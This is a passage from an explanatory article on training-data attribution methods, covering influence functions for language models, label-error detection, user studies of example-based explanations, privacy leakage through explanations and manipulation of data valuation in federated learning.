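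Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal that an analyst can calculate from the original run. Its rank correlation with the actual error size was 0.83 to 0.89. For choosing training data, looking only a few steps ahead often worked at least as well as tracing influence to the end of training.

### Language models

For large language models, both the curvature matrix and the list of gradients are too big to store. Analysts use the same main approximations as for smaller networks, replacing the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix and inverting it layer by layer with EK-FAC. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has a trillion entries, while EK-FAC works mainly with two matrices of a million entries each. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this approach to models with up to 52 billion parameters.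 Its estimates approximate the PBRF, so they do not directly predict the result of retraining the model without a given text.

TRAK uses random projection instead. For a model with 300 million parameters, the matrix that reduces each gradient to 1,024 numbers would take up more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues generate its entries as needed without storing them.

Retraining tests, including those on BERT, cover much smaller models. Ilyas and Engstrom tested GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, and Gemma-2B, with about two billion. They used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added parameters, to train Gemma to follow instructions. When they removed a random 1% of the instruction data, MAGIC predicted the loss on test questions with an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. For GPT-2, MAGIC's LDS was also close to 1 for small removals, while the other two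 methods scored below 0.4.

All of these tests start from a model pretrained on a large body of text and remove data only from the later training, so they do not show whether a score can identify which of the original texts led to an answer. The 2026 results for Llama 3.2-1B are also a reason for caution about later training. Even with the correct optimiser, the rank correlation for removing a single example from a single step was only 0.28 at the highest learning rate.

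## Which tasks does each kind of explanation serve?

Influence scores tend to pick out observations that the model fits badly or whose inputs are unusual. These observations are useful to someone checking a dataset for wrong labels, but they may puzzle someone deciding whether to trust a prediction, and displaying them can reveal whose records the model learned from. Feature scores don't display records, but in several user studies they did not help people recognise a model's mistakes.

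### Finding wrong labels

Koh and Liang tested using influence scores to decide which labels to check first. They flipped 10% of the labels in a training set of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression to detect spam, and simulated a reviewer who inspects emails in a given order and corrects any flipped label. One order ranked emails by self-influence, which estimates how much the model's loss on an email would rise after deleting it from the training data. The two baselines were highest training loss first and random order. Over 40 repetitions, the self-influence order found the flipped labels with fewer checks than either baseline.

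The comparison with loss matters most, because loss is available for any trained model at almost no extra cost. For least squares, the influence function gives

self-influence = 2eᵢ²hᵢ

The loss is eᵢ², so self-influence adds only the leverage. The table compares both with the exact result of deletion in the five-point example.

| x | Loss | Self-influence | Exact rise in loss after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
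| 1 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 24.84 |

If the outcome at x = 10 is a typing error, a reviewer who checks the points with the highest loss first will reach x = 4 and x = 1 before it. Self-influence ranks x = 10 above x = 3, but still only third. Only exact deletion ranks it first. The mislabelled images in Rubinstein and Hopkins's poisoning test present the same difficulty.

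Newer benchmarks usually report the AUC, the probability that a mislabelled observation scores higher than a correctly labelled one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes a test with 10% wrong labels, in which each self-influence score is divided by the sum of the highest scores. The sum included the top 10 scores for one network and the top 100 for another, because those numbers worked best for detection. An analyst who doesn't know which labels are wrong cannot tune the method this way.

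Other benchmarks score each training observation by its effect on the loss for separate data, which requires some labels that the analyst already trusts. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) reports that, on five text datasets with 20% of the labels flipped, a low-compute way of compressing gradients detects wrong labels about as well as ones that need more compute. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports better detection than four earlier influence estimators at every noise level. Both results help an analyst choose among influence estimators, but they don't show that any of them detects wrong labels better than loss does. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that self-influence has a firmer theoretical basis than loss, which is a reason to expect an advantage but not a measurement of one. The clearest direct comparison of influence with loss is still Koh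 and Liang's, which uses one dataset and a linear model.

Finding every wrong label and improving the model are also different tasks. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) studies the Banzhaf value, which is related to the data Shapley value but gives every subset of the data equal weight. One version counts any change in the share of neighbours that vote for the right class, and it detects randomly flipped labels well. The other counts only changes in the final prediction, so it misses wrong labels that neighbouring observations outvote. Removing the observations it identifies still raises accuracy significantly.

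For the same reason, a benchmark needs wrong labels that harm the model. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) confirms that the flipped labels raise the model's validation loss before calculating influence scores.

### Finding misleading cues

A model may rely on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data. Feature scores can expose a cue in the input, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup messages. Training examples can also expose a cue whose absence from the input causes a mistake, such as the red square in Bacha and George's sheep experiment.

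Koh and Liang created a similar problem in hospital records of 20,000 diabetic patients, each with 127 features, which they used to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under 10, of whom three returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who did not return, which left four children, three of whom had returned. The model misclassified many children in the test data as a result.

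Influence scores made the cause of the misclassification obvious, whereas the model's coefficients did not, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. For one misclassified child, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Koh and Liang then calculated how changes to those four records would affect the prediction, and found that the child indicator accounted for much of the records' influence.

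Coefficients are a weak baseline, however, because they describe the whole model, whereas SHAP values also depend on how far a patient's features are from average. Hardly any patients are children, so a child's SHAP value for the indicator would be almost its full coefficient, while many of the other 14 features might be close to average for that child. SHAP could therefore have pointed to the indicator too, but it would not have shown that the coefficient depended on four children.

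Training examples can also show that two models reach the same answer in different ways. Koh and Liang compared a neural network with a support vector machine on an image that both correctly classified as a fish. The training images that influenced the support vector machine had pixels similar to those of the test image. The two images that most helped the network shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, and some of its other helpful images were of dogs. A developer could conclude that the support vector machine was matching images superficially, but would find it harder to explain why a picture of a dog helped the network recognise a fish.

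Feature scores seem to teach people a model's cues better when they describe the whole model than when they explain single predictions. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers studied a model that separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They first saw reviews with important words highlighted, then edited new reviews, without highlights, to reduce the model's confidence. For the language model BERT, explanations of single predictions did not make them better at this than people who had seen no explanations, but word scores from a linear model trained to imitate BERT helped. Those scores are the same in every review, which probably makes them easier to learn.

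### Helping people judge a prediction

User studies of example-based explanations usually show participants the training observations most similar to the target point, which may not be the influential ones. In the five-point example, the observations closest to a target at x = 6 are at x = 4 and x = 3, and their leave-one-out effects on the prediction are 0.25 and 0.08. The observation at x = 10 is further away but has an effect of −2.2.

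The following three studies all chose examples by similarity:

- Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to judge either whether someone earned more than $50,000 or what profession a biography described. Participants first decided alone. They then saw the AI's prediction with either a LIME explanation or two similar training cases.
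- Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people whether an AI's label for an image was correct. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, and some also saw a feature map or three similar training images.
- Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right in 7 of 12 cases. Some also saw SHAP maps, two similar training images, or both.

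The table shows the participants' accuracy. The feature maps in Nguyen and colleagues' rows are from Grad-CAM.

| Study and task | Without an explanation | Feature-based | Example-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, income | 61.1% (no AI) | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, professions | 60.0% (no AI) | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, everyday images | 72.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% |
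| Nguyen and colleagues, dog breeds | 61.7% | 60.6% | 57.2% |
| Casolin and colleagues, birds | 66.9% | 65.5% | 65.4% |

Examples helped in the first three rows but not in the last two. A likely reason is that they differed in how much participants could learn from them about the AI's mistakes. Chen and colleagues showed the true answer for each similar case next to the AI's prediction, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong about comparable people. When both the AI and the participant's first answer were wrong, participants with examples reached the right answer in 10 of 40 cases. In 8 of those 10, the AI had misclassified at least one of the examples shown. Participants with LIME did so in only 4% of such cases for income and 9% for professions.

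When the AI was right and participants had started with the wrong answer, they switched to the right answer more often with LIME (71% of the time for income and 72% for professions) than with examples (67% and 58%). But LIME also reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong, and the reduction was significant for professions.

Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory. Most of the 26 participants had considerable experience with machine learning. No one saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so the study cannot separate the benefit of the examples from that of the prediction.

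Casolin and colleagues left the labels off their examples to keep the amount of information similar across conditions. They measured how often participants kept a correct first answer when the AI's advice was wrong. On average, participants did so 89% of the time without explanations, 84% with SHAP, 79% with examples and 73% with both. Examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, so an explanation can improve understanding and still lead people to accept bad advice.

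Nguyen and colleagues retrieved similar images only from the class that the AI had predicted. For everyday objects, people could often see that the images did not match. Similar dog breeds are harder to tell apart, so the retrieved images may have made a wrong label look plausible. The AI was wrong on two thirds of the images in the study's pool, so someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group in the dog experiment.

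The same study included a map from a program that finds the main object in an image without using the classifier. On everyday images, people with this map scored 72.1%, about the same as with Grad-CAM. For ordinary images in realistic proportions, the AI alone scored 80.8%. People with confidence scores alone reached 84.8%, and maps raised this to as much as 88.8%. Because these maps included the one made without the classifier, part of the benefit may come from directing attention to the object.

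Two other experiments also had mixed results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications. Accuracy improved with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the application that would reverse the AI's decision, but not with feature-based explanations. Participants found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, an experiment on mushroom picking, showing people similar training images improved their decisions more than showing them Grad-CAM maps or descriptions of the network's internal concepts. The effects varied by mushroom, and explanations seemed to work especially well when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI.

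These results don't apply to examples chosen by influence. *RelatIF* (2020) points out that influence functions often return unusual or misclassified training examples with high loss, which don't inspire confidence in the model. It instead favors examples whose influence on the prediction is large relative to their effect on the whole model.

In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) object that high-loss examples can be what a user needs when the target point is ambiguous. They also show that influential examples can be repetitive. For one spam message, influence functions returned four nearly identical messages, all labelled spam, which gave the user no information about the model's decision boundary. AIDE therefore groups influential examples by whether they support the prediction and whether their label matches it. It shows supporting examples with either label when the prediction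 seems correct, and examples from all four groups when the prediction is wrong.

The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) concludes that influential examples are harder to interpret than similar ones and calls for user studies. Nematov and colleagues include a user study based on ratings, but ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. In Cau and Spano's study, for instance, participants decided more accurately with the explanations they found harder to understand.

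### Protecting the people in the training data

An explanation may reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a hospital, this shows that the person was a patient. *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) measures how much feature-based and observation-based explanations reveal about whose records were in the training data.

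The feature-based explanations came from a network trained on the shopping records of 10,000 customers. Training tends to make a network's output less sensitive to small changes near the training observations, so a small gradient with respect to the input suggests that a record was in the training data. A simple rule based on the gradient's size identified training records almost as well as a second neural network that used the whole explanation. Both did somewhat worse than an attack that used the model's full list of class probabilities and the true label. Two other feature methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, revealed less about which records were in the training data.

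The shopping network fitted its training data much better than new data, which made these attacks easier. When Shokri and colleagues reduced this overfitting as far as they could, the attacks did only slightly better than guessing, but the model also became less accurate.

Observation-based explanations directly reveal training records. Shokri and colleagues queried models with their own training inputs and checked whether each input appeared among the observations that most influenced its prediction. They calculated influence with Koh and Liang's method. One model was a neural network that distinguishes dogs from fish, and another was a regression on hospital data.

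| Training records | Most influential | Among top 5 | Among top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and fish images, all | 26% | 36% | 39% |
| Dog and fish images, 15 with birds | 64% | 85% | 90% |
| Hospital patients, all | 34% | 64% | 77% |
| Hospital patients, youngest age group | 67% | 100% | 100% |

For a support vector machine on the same images, about 90% of training images were their own most influential observation.

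Shokri and colleagues conclude that minorities face a greater risk, but their results for people are mixed. Patients up to about age 10 made up less than 0.1% of the hospital data. Among all patients up to about 20, 20% were their own most influential observation, compared with 34% overall. The figure was 38% for African American patients and 25% for Asian American patients. How unusual a record is may matter more than the size of the person's group.

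The five-point example shows why unusual records are exposed. If the explanation reveals only the observation with the largest leave-one-out effect, queries at x = 1, 3, 4 and 10 all return the observation at x = 10, and a query at x = 2 returns the one at x = 1. Only the observation at x = 10 is its own explanation.

These five queries also reveal only two observations, which illustrates a limit on reconstructing a whole dataset. Shokri and colleagues sent 1,000 random queries and received ten records for each, but recovered less than 2% of the images and about 3% of the hospital records. Queries that resembled real data recovered many more records, until the same ones kept reappearing.

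Choosing examples by similarity instead of influence would not solve the problem. The closest match to a training record is the record itself, so showing the nearest neighbour would confirm every correct guess that a record was in the training data.

### Paying people for their data

When several organisations train a model together, they can use observation-level scores to divide the payment. Feature scores could do this only if each organisation supplied different columns, and similar columns would then create the same ambiguity as the duplicated column in the regression example.

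An owner's score depends on what the other owners supply, even without deliberate manipulation. If a second owner submits a copy of the observation at x = 10, the original's leave-one-out score falls almost to zero. With data Shapley values, the second owner gets half the credit despite adding almost nothing new.

Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, show that a participant can also raise its score on purpose. They studied federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates to a central server. They let the participant with the lowest Shapley-based score out of ten manipulate its contribution, and its rank rose to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of three image datasets and three networks. Scores based on leaving out one participant at a time could be manipulated too. Participants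 who already ranked high gained little.

The model's accuracy fell in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and rose in the other three, by up to 7.1, although Gao and colleagues describe it as preserved. An operator would have no run without manipulation for comparison and might not notice a drop of that size. A standard filter for suspicious updates did not reliably identify the manipulator either. Paying participants by score therefore requires a separate check on what each one supplied, which is difficult when the data never leave their owners.
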